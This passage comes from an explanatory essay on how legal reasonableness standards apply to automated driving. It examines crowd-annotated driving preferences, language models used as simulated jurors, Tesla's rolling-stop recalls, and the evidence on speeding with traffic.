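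When the crowd is evenly split, no method can do well, and a court might accept either choice. But the last column shows that the rulebook also disagreed with the crowd on about 13% of the pairs where more than nine in ten annotators agreed, or roughly 100 pairs. Random noise in the judgements can't explain many of these disagreements. Either the rulebook or the crowd was wrong, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures, because the crowd's choice is correct by definition in those figures.

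### A pedestrian and a centre line

In one pair of videos, the car hits a vehicle in the first and a pedestrian in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The random forest and logistic regression both ranked the collision with the pedestrian higher.

The rulebook can't make this mistake, because hitting a pedestrian breaks its highest-priority rule, but the learned models can. Logistic regression will choose driving that hits a pedestrian if the weighted violations in the alternative add up to more. Such collisions were also rare in the data, so the models probably had few chances to learn how bad they are. Helou and colleagues say they could have given collisions more weight in training, although about 14% of the pairs already included one. A model can therefore agree with the crowd four times out of five and still make a terrible choice in the case most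 likely to reach a court.

Oddly, five annotators also preferred the collision with the pedestrian. They may not have noticed it, because Helou and colleagues used an old version of their simulator, and its videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit anything.

The second example supports the crowd's judgement over the rulebook's. The car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or moves briefly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators thought moving over was more reasonable. The rulebook ranked it lower because it puts driving on the correct side above leaving room for other vehicles. The crowd's answer resembles the court's in *Tedla*, where the walkers had a good reason to be on the wrong side of the highway.

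To fix this, Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a high-priority rule if it falls below some threshold, and learning the threshold from data. That would work for the centre line, but it also writes custom into the rules. A developer could use the same method to learn that rolling through a stop sign at two miles an hour doesn't count as a violation, whereas negligence per se generally makes no allowance for small violations.

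The crowd wasn't always more lenient than the experts. In one pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that passed a pedestrian on the road slowly to one that passed much faster, although the rulebook gave the slower car a worse clearance score. The experts had put too little weight on speed. In another pair, all 14 annotators rejected a lane change made to leave more room for a pedestrian who wasn't on the road. They seem to have found it too cautious. The judgements also showed that the rulebook needed rules about yielding to people on crosswalks, which a driver's handbook would have shown too.

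The study provides the least evidence on rolling stops and speeding, where ordinary driving departs most obviously from the traffic code. The simulated streets had no stop signs, so nobody judged a case like the empty junction. They did have speed limits, but people find it hard to judge speed from a simulated video, so the judgements are weak evidence of how much speeding the crowd would tolerate. The simulation also had no traffic lights or bicycles, and the weather was always sunny. Other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so pushy driving never forced anyone to brake.

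### A second rulebook on the same judgements

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a new rulebook against the Reasonable Crowd. They started with 19 rules, which can be put in more than 10^35 orders. They therefore sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. Rules directly affecting people's safety came first, and rules about staying on the road and on the correct side came second.

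This rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs without any tuning, and on 81.8% after Chang and colleagues adjusted thresholds such as the minimum distance from a pedestrian. When they reordered the groups separately for each scenario, with safety always first, agreement rose to about 86%. That last figure is probably too high, because there are only about 18 pairs per scenario and they appear to have graded each reordered rulebook on the same judgements they used to reorder it. Still, people plausibly want different priorities in different traffic.

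The results also depended on how the rules were defined. By default, a car was on the wrong side of the road if any part of it was over the line. When Chang and colleagues counted only the car's centre, the rulebook's verdict changed for 69 pairs and its agreement with the crowd fell by two points. Here a programmer, perhaps without noticing that it is a choice, settles a detail that a legislature would normally settle in the wording of a traffic law.

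In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook favoured moving away from them, such as by changing lanes, while most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues think the annotators didn't blame the car for being close to the pedestrians because the pedestrians had caused it. Under negligence law, that alone wouldn't be enough to justify holding course. In *Lifson*, the pedestrian was crossing where there was no marked crosswalk, but the court still left open whether the driver had been careful. Holding course may well be right in the simulated scene, but the reason would be that an abrupt swerve can endanger someone else.

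### What people mean by "reasonable"

Even if a better simulator and a larger crowd removed all of these limits, the results would measure the legal standard only if ordinary people meant roughly what the law means by "reasonable". Scholars disagree about whether the word refers to what people usually do or to what they ought to do. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) tested whether it blends the two.

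If "reasonable" means average, people's estimates of a reasonable amount should scatter around estimates of the average. If it means ideal, they should scatter around the ideal, and if it means a blend of the two, they should fall in between. Tobia asked 48 people for the reasonable amount of 20 everyday things, such as hours of television in a day, and compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and the ideal. The mean reasonable amount fell between the two for 17 of the 20 things, and for 18 of the 20 when another 59 people answered while imagining that they were jurors.

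A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities that resemble real legal questions. Participants thought the average delay before a criminal trial was 17 weeks, the ideal was seven, and the legally reasonable delay was ten. Eleven of the 13 quantities followed this pattern, whether or not people imagined themselves as jurors. The statistical support was weaker without the juror framing, where the ideal alone predicted the answers almost as well as the blend of average and ideal did.

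Later work supports the general idea. *The Nature of Reasonableness*, a cross-cultural study by Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, found that the concept has a common core across languages, legal systems and levels of legal expertise. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that ordinary reasonableness is an intermediate standard, not an intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral ideal.

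Tobia's 2018 experiments included no questions about driving, but the idea that people blend the average and the ideal can be applied to a stop sign. Suppose people believe that the average driver crosses the stop line at an empty junction at four miles an hour, while the ideal driver comes to a full stop. They would then judge a reasonable speed to be somewhere in between, perhaps two miles an hour. The traffic code requires a full stop, and under negligence per se, failing to make one is usually negligent. If Tobia's pattern holds for driving, a crowd asked about reasonableness will tend to excuse part of any violation it believes is common.

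People might instead treat a clear traffic rule as decisive, in which case the average would no longer influence their judgments. The Reasonable Crowd can't show whether they do, because it included no stop signs.

### Language models as reasonable people

The mock jurors in Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021) were influenced even more strongly by what others would do, and did not rely on cost. In the first experiment, 99 people were given a Delaware jury instruction and each decided four cases. In one, a plaintiff suffered burns that a haulage company would have prevented by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides. Participants learned that either 10% or 90% of companies in its position would have bought such trucks, and that the trucks would save society $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra.

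Across the four cases, 77% of verdicts went against the defendant when most others would have taken the precaution, compared with 49% when few would have. But Jaeger found that only 19 participants gave verdicts that followed custom in every case, and only five gave verdicts that followed cost. Most people also used something else, and 42% found the defendant negligent even when its conduct was both customary and economically justified.

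Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated this experiment with seven language models in place of people. He had the models impersonate 99 invented people, whose descriptions included age, education and politics. He ran each case in a fresh session so that a model couldn't make its answers consistent with earlier ones. He also ran the whole experiment without the descriptions, bringing the planned total to 5,544 responses.

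All but one of the models put more weight on custom than on cost, as Jaeger's participants had. Law textbooks teach something closer to the reverse, so the models had probably picked up how people talk about carelessness and weren't just repeating doctrine. But both factors affected the models' ratings more than people's. On a 21-point scale of negligence, moving from a rare precaution to a common one raised the human ratings by about 5 points and the models' ratings by 9.7, and the effect of cost was about four times as large in the models.

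Arbel concludes that the models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters. He acknowledges that he can't entirely rule out leakage, in which a model has already seen something of the original study. His modest proposal is that judges could consult simulated opinion as they consult a dictionary. He treats negligence as a partly descriptive and partly normative standard, so a model can help with what people think, but humans still have to decide what the law should require.

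Some developers already use a model to generate preference labels, as in *VL-DPO*, and they could easily ask it which trajectory is more reasonable instead of which is better. If the model gives custom as much weight as Arbel's models did, and treats rolling stops as normal, it could label them reasonable more often than the people it imitates would. Training on those labels would move the car further from the standard in *The T.J. Hooper*, which treats custom only as evidence.

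### Raters compared with jurors

A weakness of the studies by Helou, Tobia and Jaeger is that they all recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, so any similarity in their results may partly reflect the sort of person who does small tasks online. The participants also did not sit through a trial.

Annotators and jurors also answer different questions. An annotator has to choose between two trajectories, even if both are dreadful, while a juror decides whether one person's conduct fell below a standard. The 29 annotators who preferred hitting the vehicle didn't say that hitting it was reasonable, and a jury might find that a careful driver would have hit nothing. If both trajectories are perfectly careful, the preference may be a matter of taste, and neither driver would be negligent.

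Developers could fix this by asking annotators a different question, such as whether a careful driver would have done what the video shows. It would be harder to give them the evidence that jurors get. Jurors may hear what the driver knew beforehand, what could be seen from the driver's seat, and whether a collision would have happened anyway. Lawyers for each side also point out weaknesses in the other's account. An annotator sees only a short simulated video, and it may not even be clear from it whether there was a crash.

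The three studies in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* suggest that ordinary judgements of reasonableness depend on how things turned out. Hindsight tends to make jurors severe, but it should make annotators lenient, since most driving clips end safely. The same person could approve of a rolling stop as an annotator and condemn it as a juror only because the second one ended in harm.

Waymo's raters get much more specific guidance than jurors do. Jaeger notes that jurors typically hear about the reasonable person at the end of a tiring trial, with little further guidance, and that the judge may not be allowed to answer questions about it. He cites a mock-jury study in which fewer than 40% of participants could identify the definition of negligence in a multiple-choice question.

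Deliberation is harder to reproduce. Jurors have to explain themselves to one another and reach a verdict together, so a juror who noticed the pedestrian can correct one who didn't. Annotators vote alone, and a formula combines their votes. A developer could let raters discuss difficult clips, as public deliberation exercises in Britain have done with automated vehicles, but this would cost far more than collecting 40,560 separate votes.

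Unlike a jury, a crowd can judge driving before anyone is hurt and compare hundreds of situations, and a developer can check its answers by asking more people. Two juries that hear the same evidence may disagree, and neither will say how far a car should move over to pass a cyclist. The law mostly leaves trade-offs like that to a jury, and for these a crowd's judgement is decent evidence of what a jury might accept. Juries usually don't decide whether running a stop sign was reasonable, because under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law generally counts as negligence.

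## Rolling stops and Tesla's 2022 recall

The Reasonable Crowd's simulated streets had no stop signs, but Tesla was already testing rolling stops on real ones. In October 2020 the carmaker sent a software update to a small group of owners who were trying out Full Self-Driving (Beta), or FSD, a driver assistance system for city streets. The update let their cars pass some stop signs without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company later filed with the federal government, a car would do this only under seven conditions:

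1. The driver had turned the feature on in the FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

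If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The feature lasted 15 months. Claims Journal reported that it drew attention on social media, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began asking questions. Tesla met the agency on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 cars and used a software update to switch the feature off. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature.

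Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He wrote that the car simply slowed to about 2 miles an hour and carried on if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians.

### A state rule and a federal defect

NHTSA doesn't enforce the state laws that require drivers to stop at stop signs, so it relied on a federal ban on selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Claims Journal, the agency said at the time that such defects include "intentional design choices that are unsafe", so a feature can be defective even if it works as its engineers intended. But breaking the traffic code doesn't by itself make a feature defective, because the federal test is whether the feature poses an unreasonable risk.

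Neither Tesla nor NHTSA published an estimate of that risk. Tesla wrote that entering the junction without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision", and NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), is no more specific. Much lawful driving may also increase the risk of collision, so these statements don't explain why the added risk was unreasonable.

Tesla filed the recall voluntarily, and no court reviewed it. The company's web page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, but Tesla made the decision the day after a second meeting with the regulator. A software update costs little, and a company might reasonably prefer one to a long dispute, even if it expected to win. The recall is therefore good evidence that NHTSA will object to a deliberately illegal manoeuvre,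 but weak evidence that rolling through an empty junction is careless.

Brad Templeton (2022), who writes about self-driving cars, doubted in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* that the agency should have this power. He pointed out that NHTSA had never stopped a company from selling a car that can go 100 miles an hour, or one whose cruise control the driver can set that high. An ordinary car will also drive straight through a stop sign if nobody presses the brake. These comparisons are fair, but in each the driver decides where to break the law, whereas Tesla's software chose which junctions to roll through.

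### How often people stop

Tesla's feature broke the traffic code but was well within what drivers customarily do. Feest (1968), in *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, watched drivers at stop signs in California, where the law already required a full stop. When there was no cross traffic, about 15% of them complied. Another 58% rolled through at 2 to 10 miles an hour, and 22% at 10 to 20, according to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a review of studies on a website about Arizona cycling law. Tesla's feature had a limit of 5.6 miles an hour, so its cars would have rolled through more slowly than many of those drivers.

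In later studies that the review collects, the share of drivers who stopped fully when no traffic forced them to was 24% in 1986, 1% in 1997 and just under 5% in 2007. The 1% comes from four residential junctions where the signs seem to have been put up to slow traffic, and where the share had fallen from about 37% over 17 years. The 24% counts only drivers who stood still for two seconds, which is longer than the law requires. The figures therefore aren't directly comparable, but most drivers broke the rule in every study.

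Drivers also seem to adjust to the danger. In a 1981 study of 2,830 drivers at 66 junctions, violations were more common where the main road was quiet, and on quiet roads they were more common where drivers could see further. Tesla's conditions match this habit fairly closely. A system that imitates drivers could learn the habit without anyone writing the conditions down.

### The feature under the other standards

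No one appears to have asked raters about this feature, but they would probably have liked it. Under Waymo's published scheme the car could still score 8 out of 10, and raters without instructions might not deduct anything. Raters would also see few clips that worried them unless the detection had failed, because the seven conditions allow the car to roll only when it detects nobody nearby.

Owners had to opt in to rolling stops by choosing a driving mode called "Assertive", but Templeton accepted that many of them didn't know the car could do it. Their choice is therefore weaker evidence that they preferred rolling stops than that they wanted a less timid car.

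The feature is hard to defend under negligence per se. Suppose a car rolls through a stop sign at 5 miles an hour and hits a cyclist its cameras missed. The driver, who remains responsible while using driver assistance, has broken a safety statute and needs an excuse. But the feature was designed for calm conditions, when there is hardly ever a good reason not to stop. The driver could still dispute causation, since a car that stopped and then pulled away might have hit the same unseen cyclist.

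The Hand formula is more favourable to rolling stops, at least in principle. Suppose a car making a full stop brakes at 2 metres per second squared, stands still for half a second, and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. This takes about two seconds longer than rolling at a steady 5.6 miles an hour, and at $20 an hour that time is worth 1.1 cents. If an injury costs $500,000, the roll is reasonable only if it causes fewer than one extra injury in 45 million rolls. At the 2 miles an hour that Musk described, a full stop takes about one second longer than rolling, and the limit is roughly one in 90 million.

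The feature may have met this standard, but Tesla's 15 months without a known crash were too little evidence to establish that. If n independent rolls cause no injuries, we can be 95% confident only that the risk per roll is below about 3/n. Showing a risk below one in 45 million would therefore take about 135 million rolls without an injury. Claims Journal reported that the number of cars with FSD grew from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022. If there were 3,000 cars until that September, the number then rose steadily, and every car made five rolling stops a day, the fleet made about 24 million before the recall. That is a generous guess, since not every owner had chosen the mode.

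### The case for rolling, and the reply

The best argument for the feature is that it was more cautious than the people it copied. A human driver may roll through a stop while looking at a phone, but the software checks its cameras continuously and stops if it sees anyone. Templeton calculated that a car at this speed can stop in 1.1 feet. He added that many countries use yield signs or roundabouts where Americans use stop signs, and have better safety records. One of the studies in *Stop Sign Compliance* offers similar support. It found that most crashes at rural two-way stops seem to happen because drivers misjudge oncoming traffic, not because they ignore the sign.

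That argument is strongest if the software detects everyone, but the fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the car detects, not on who is there. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the car can still meet both conditions and roll through, because of the same error that makes rolling dangerous. A full stop gives the software and the supervising driver another moment to detect the cyclist, and the cyclist another moment to notice the car. The stopping distance also leaves out the delay before braking starts. If that delay is half a second, a car at 5.6 miles an hour travels another 4 feet. Templeton replied that a total failure of perception is dangerous anywhere on the road. That is true, but legislators have required an extra precaution at stop signs.

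Pedestrians also use the stop as a signal. Someone waiting at the kerb may step out once a car has stopped, and may hesitate if it keeps creeping. The software may correctly classify that person as outside the junction and roll through, even though they were about to cross. The use of yield signs abroad doesn't fully resolve this problem, because people at those junctions know that cars may not stop.

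The number of cars also matters. Tesla's decision applied to every car with the feature on, not just to one car at one junction as a driver's does, and those cars would share the same blind spots. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports that about 2.9 million Teslas have been equipped with FSD. If each rolled through one stop sign a day at the limit of one injury in 45 million rolls, they would cause about 23 injuries a year and save roughly 580,000 hours.

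Another objection, which a commenter on Templeton's post attributes to the safety analyst Philip Koopman, is that Tesla was deciding when to break the law on the driver's behalf, without asking each time, while the driver bore the full liability. This objection seems right even if the roll was safe. An owner who had read all seven conditions could at least have decided whether to accept that liability, but owners reportedly learned of the conditions from the recall.

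### Letting cyclists yield

A legislature that thinks full stops are unnecessary can change the rule. Several US states have done this for cyclists, who must slow down and give way at a stop sign but needn't stop if nobody is coming.

The arguments for these laws partly resemble those for Tesla's feature. In the comments on *Stop Sign Compliance*, supporters of an Arizona proposal argued that cyclists have a clear view of the junction and that starting from a standstill takes effort. Under the Hand formula, the burden of stopping is greater for a cyclist than for a driver, who only has to press a pedal. A bicycle is also much lighter than a car, so it usually poses less danger to other people. A legislature could let cyclists roll through stop signs and still require cars to stop without being inconsistent.

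Thompson (2024), in *'Rolling Stop' Laws for Bicyclists Are Safe, Study Suggests*, described experiments at Oregon State University with bicycle and car simulators. Both riders and drivers behaved safely at junctions once they knew how the law worked. That is encouraging, although simulators can't measure rare injuries. It also suggests that legislation has an advantage over a software setting, because other road users can learn the new rule. A state could pass Tesla's seven conditions into law for cars. It would have to debate them in public first, and a rolling stop that met them would then no longer count as negligence per se.

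### The second recall

Concerns about FSD continued after Tesla turned off the rolling-stop feature. In September 2022, *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign* (Nedelea, 2022) reported that a driver had received a ticket after his car failed to stop while using FSD. This was one driver's account, but NHTSA soon had its own concerns, and on January 25, 2023 it asked Tesla for another recall, covering four kinds of manoeuvre. Tesla agreed on February 7 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The recall covered 362,758 cars.

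NHTSA and Tesla described the stop-sign problem differently. NHTSA wrote that a car might enter the junction without coming to a complete stop. Tesla referred to the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly at junctions with no other road users. By Tesla's description, the car stopped, but someone thought the stop was too short. If so, the car may not have broken the traffic code.

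Tesla also wrote that the manoeuvres could infringe "local traffic laws or customs", but the two conflict at an empty stop sign, where a car that follows the custom breaks the law. NHTSA was clearer that the law mattered. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) quotes the agency's finding of an unreasonable risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". This finding ties the federal test to state traffic codes much more directly than the 2022 documents did.

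In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla said it "has decided that a defect" related to safety exists. Federal rules require that sentence, so Tesla could sign it while disagreeing with the regulator. Similar language in other recalls is therefore weak evidence of what the manufacturer believes.

### Training a car to stop

Later in 2023 Tesla moved to a version of FSD that learned to drive from video. Musk demonstrated it in a livestream that August with Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported Musk's claim that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed but drove over the stop marking without stopping.

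Elluswamy said, citing Tesla's data, that only 0.5% of people fully stop at stop signs. This is lower than the figure in any of the roadside studies above, perhaps because a car's sensors record slow rolls that an observer would count as stops. If Elluswamy's figure is right, 1,000 ordinary recordings of drivers at stop signs would contain about five full stops, so a system that simply imitated typical driving would learn to roll and would not meet the regulators' standard. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted.

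Tesla has since described FSD as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". In *Article 39*, a page about the system's regulatory approval, the company lists obeying traffic rules among the properties that emerge from this training. Imitation may work for red lights, which drivers mostly obey. For stop signs, the developer has to select examples from the unusual drivers who stop completely, or add a reward or rule that makes the car stop.

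Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (2026) reports that by August 2026 FSD came to a full stop, and sometimes stopped twice, first at the line and again after creeping forward for a better view. This is weak evidence because Basenor sells Tesla accessories and did no testing of its own, but it fits what Musk said about the training. Some owners complain that the car must obey a rule that police officers ignore.

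### Missing the sign

A car can also run a stop sign because it fails to recognise the sign. No rater would prefer that, and switching off a feature wouldn't fix it. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (November 2026) reported that FSD was misidentifying road signs, which is a failure of perception rather than a choice about how to drive.

It is unclear which kind of failure caused a fatal crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey. On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic turning left, according to the state police. Stephen Field, the Civic's 82-year-old driver, died. More than a year later, Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Carmakers must file these reports when driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of a crash. In this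 one, Tesla had marked the system as "Verified Engaged".

Tesla also recorded a speed of 4 miles an hour before the crash. That would fit a rolling stop. But as Electrek notes, it doesn't fit well with a fatal impact that set off the airbags, so the cars may have collided at a different speed. Tesla redacted the description of the crash and the software version. The car may have been using Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, which doesn't respond to stop signs. The driver may also have pressed the accelerator.

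The feature from 2020 is an unlikely explanation because Tesla had disabled it more than three years earlier, and it was supposed to let the car roll only when it detected no relevant moving cars nearby. Newer software might have learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs, or might have failed to detect the sign or the Civic. The redacted description and the car's data could probably show which of these happened. The police investigation was still open in September 2026.

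Federal records have other gaps. In October 2025 NHTSA began auditing Tesla's crash reporting after finding numerous reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A separate federal inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD covers how well the system detects and responds to signs.

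## Speeding with the flow of traffic

Drivers who speed along with everyone else have a better argument than drivers who roll through an empty junction, who can plead only convenience and custom. Suppose a car keeps to the posted limit of 65 miles an hour on a highway where nearly everyone is doing 75. Drivers who catch up with it have to brake or change lanes, and occasionally one of them will do it badly. Obeying the traffic code would then add risk, which is roughly why the court in *Tedla* excused two people for walking on the wrong side of the road.

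In August 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer on Google's self-driving project, told Reuters that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 miles an hour when the traffic around them was speeding, because going slower could be dangerous.

### Speed differences and crashes

The argument draws heavily on a 1964 study by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon compared the reported speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on main rural highways in 11 states with the speeds of some 290,000 drivers using the same roads. Cars going slightly faster than average had the fewest crashes per mile. The crash rate rose at lower and higher speeds, forming a U-shaped curve, and was highest for very slow cars.

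Solomon's speeds for the crashed cars came from accident reports, so they were largely guesses by drivers and police officers. Bad guesses can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. Suppose one car in 1,000 really travels 25 miles an hour below the average, and the reports wrongly put two of every 100 crashed cars in that group. The group will seem to crash more than 20 times as often as other cars, even if its drivers are no worse than anyone else.

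Many of the slow cars were also about to turn, or had just pulled out of a driveway. Turning across traffic is risky, but we can't learn much from that about a car cruising at the limit. When West and Dunn left turning vehicles out of a similar analysis in 1971, much of the extra risk for slow cars disappeared.

The mechanism behind the argument is still real. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian road safety researcher, showed in the same year that a car near the median speed passes, and is passed by, the fewest other cars. If there are 40 cars to the mile, all doing 75 mph, 400 of them an hour will pass a car doing 65. But a car doing 85 would also pass 400 an hour, so this is a reason to match the traffic, not to speed in general. Hauer's result is also about how often cars pass each other, and nearly all of those passes are harmless.

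Better measurements came from Australia in 1997, when Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes in 60-kilometre-an-hour (37 mph) zones and measured the speeds of 604 other cars at the same places. They left out cars that were turning. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 kilometres an hour above the limit, and they found no significant extra risk for cars below it. In a 2001 study of rural roads by the same group, cars travelling slower than the average speed of the traffic had a lower risk.

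These studies avoid Solomon's main errors, but they are small, and reconstructing speeds from wreckage introduces other errors. They also didn't cover crowded American freeways, where the flow argument is most plausible. A car holding the limit on such a road may cause a little extra trouble, but it seems nobody has shown that this outweighs the danger of going faster.

A developer has another reason to care, because a large fleet, unlike a single car, can change how fast highway traffic moves. In 2019 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, estimated from 25 years of data that a 5 mph increase in a state's maximum speed limit was associated with an 8% higher death rate on interstates and freeways. Thousands of automated vehicles help keep traffic fast if they match the speed of speeding drivers, but would probably slow some of the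 drivers behind them if they kept to the limit.

### Ten miles an hour over

Speed matters more than drivers tend to expect, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. If a car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate a, it stops in a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car on a street with a 30 limit. The car takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

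| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | Stops just short |
| 35 mph | 25.3 m | 19 mph |
| 40 mph | 31.8 m | 29 mph |

The car doing 40 is still going 29 miles an hour when it reaches the point where the car doing 30 has stopped. Brian Tefft, in a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated that the average pedestrian's risk of death is 10% when hit at 23 miles an hour and 25% at 32. The risk of severe injury reaches 50% at 31. A pedestrian whom the slower car would just miss therefore has something like a one-in-five chance of being killed by the faster one.

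The same formula applies on the highway. If a car traveling at 65 mph has just enough room to stop before a stationary queue, the same car traveling at 75 mph would hit the queue at 39 mph.

A developer could reply that software reacts faster than people do. In this example, an attentive person driving at the 30 mph limit who takes a second and a half to brake would hit the pedestrian at full speed, and an automated car doing 40 would hit slightly less hard. That is a decent answer if the only aim is to beat the average driver, but it is a poor one in a negligence case. American courts generally consider a defendant's superior skill when judging whether it took reasonable care, and a developer whose car can avoid the pedestrian by doing 30 has no obvious excuse for letting it do 40.

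The Hand formula can also give a rough answer for the highway. Driving ten miles at 75 instead of 65 saves 74 seconds, worth 41 cents at $20 an hour. If an injury costs $500,000, speeding is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra injury in about 12 million miles. Americans suffer roughly nine road injuries in that distance, averaged over all roads, so speeding would have to add less than about a ninth of the national average risk. Freeways are safer than other roads, so the same percentage increase in risk causes fewer injuries there, but the Adelaide results suggest that going 10 miles an hour over the limit usually adds more risk than the time saved justifies.

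### The traffic code and the flow defence

In addition to posted limits, California has a basic speed law, which forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A car going 50 mph in thick fog can break this law even where the posted limit is 65.

A third California rule forbids driving so slowly that the car blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View used this rule to stop one of Google's small prototypes, which Google had capped at 25 mph. It was going 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, and cars were backing up behind it. The officer explained the rule to the people on board and let them go.

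The rule against impeding traffic doesn't help a speeding driver, because it exempts anyone who is going slowly to comply with the law. A car at the posted limit isn't legally impeding traffic, even if a long queue forms behind it. It must generally use the right-hand lane if other cars are going faster, which removes much of the danger used to justify speeding with the flow.

The speed of surrounding traffic can help a driver contest a speeding ticket only under some kinds of limit. California's 65 mph highway limit is absolute, so the speed of other cars is no defence. Some lower limits, such as 25 mph in a residential district, are only presumptive, and the driver may prove that a higher speed was safe in the conditions, including the surrounding traffic. In a California civil case, breaking a presumptive limit also doesn't establish negligence by itself, and the injured person has to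 prove that the speed was careless. Negligence per se is therefore weaker for some speeding than for running a stop sign.

Where the speed limit is absolute, a driver who says that everybody was speeding is pleading custom, which *Robinson* rejected as an excuse for breaking a safety rule. To rely on *Tedla*, the driver would have to show that obeying the limit would have been more dangerous than breaking it at that place and moment. A driver who had to get clear of a swerving truck might be able to show this, but one who had been doing 75 for twenty minutes with a free lane to the right almost certainly couldn't.

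The injured person must still prove that the extra speed contributed to the harm. An automated vehicle makes this easier because it records its speed and the moment it began to brake. A lawyer could repeat the calculation above with real figures and show where the car would have stopped if it had kept to the limit.

Police tolerance of speeding is a decision about enforcement and does not change the limit. In Britain, police guidelines indicate a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 miles an hour, so the threshold in a 30 zone is 35 miles an hour. In the example above, a car travelling at 35 hits the pedestrian at 19 miles an hour.

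### How passengers want to be driven

Many cars would speed if they copied their owners, but people may not want to ride in a car that drives as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course, and the researchers told them to treat the speed limits as usual. On a later visit, they rode as passengers through parts of the course in four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

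Participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but about half of them had misidentified it. Recordings of a person's driving and ratings from the same person could therefore lead developers to build quite different cars.

But the evidence is thin. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and nearly all the participants were under 25. Basu and colleagues measured defensiveness mainly by the gaps cars left, and also by braking and speed at junctions, so the study doesn't show whether passengers want the car to obey a speed limit. The simulator also didn't move, and passengers who can't feel acceleration may misjudge speed.

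Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) came closer to the question in *MAVERIC*. They asked people in a moving simulator to drive at their usual speed for a highway with a 55 mph limit. Their software learned to represent each person's driving style as three numbers, which it could then adjust to make the driving more or less aggressive. Between the most cautious and most aggressive settings, the average speed rose from 54.5 mph, just under the limit, to nearly 79 mph, more than 20 over it.

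Twenty-four new participants then rode in a car that mimicked their driving and in altered versions of it. More than 20% preferred the more aggressive version and more than 25% the more cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution, while self-described fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy. Schrum and colleagues note that this last result conflicts with earlier work, in which aggressive drivers wanted a calmer car. With only 24 participants, the result may be due to chance.

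A 2022 study by Chen Peng and colleagues at the University of Leeds also used a moving simulator and 24 participants. The participants found recorded human driving more comfortable than a machine-learned style, and preferred the defensive recording to the aggressive one, especially on difficult roads. Those who seek strong sensations found the aggressive driving more natural.

Passengers seem to lean towards caution, though a sizeable minority want the opposite. A developer can satisfy both groups by offering a choice of driving modes, but other road users would have no say in which mode is used.

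### The crashes that would remain

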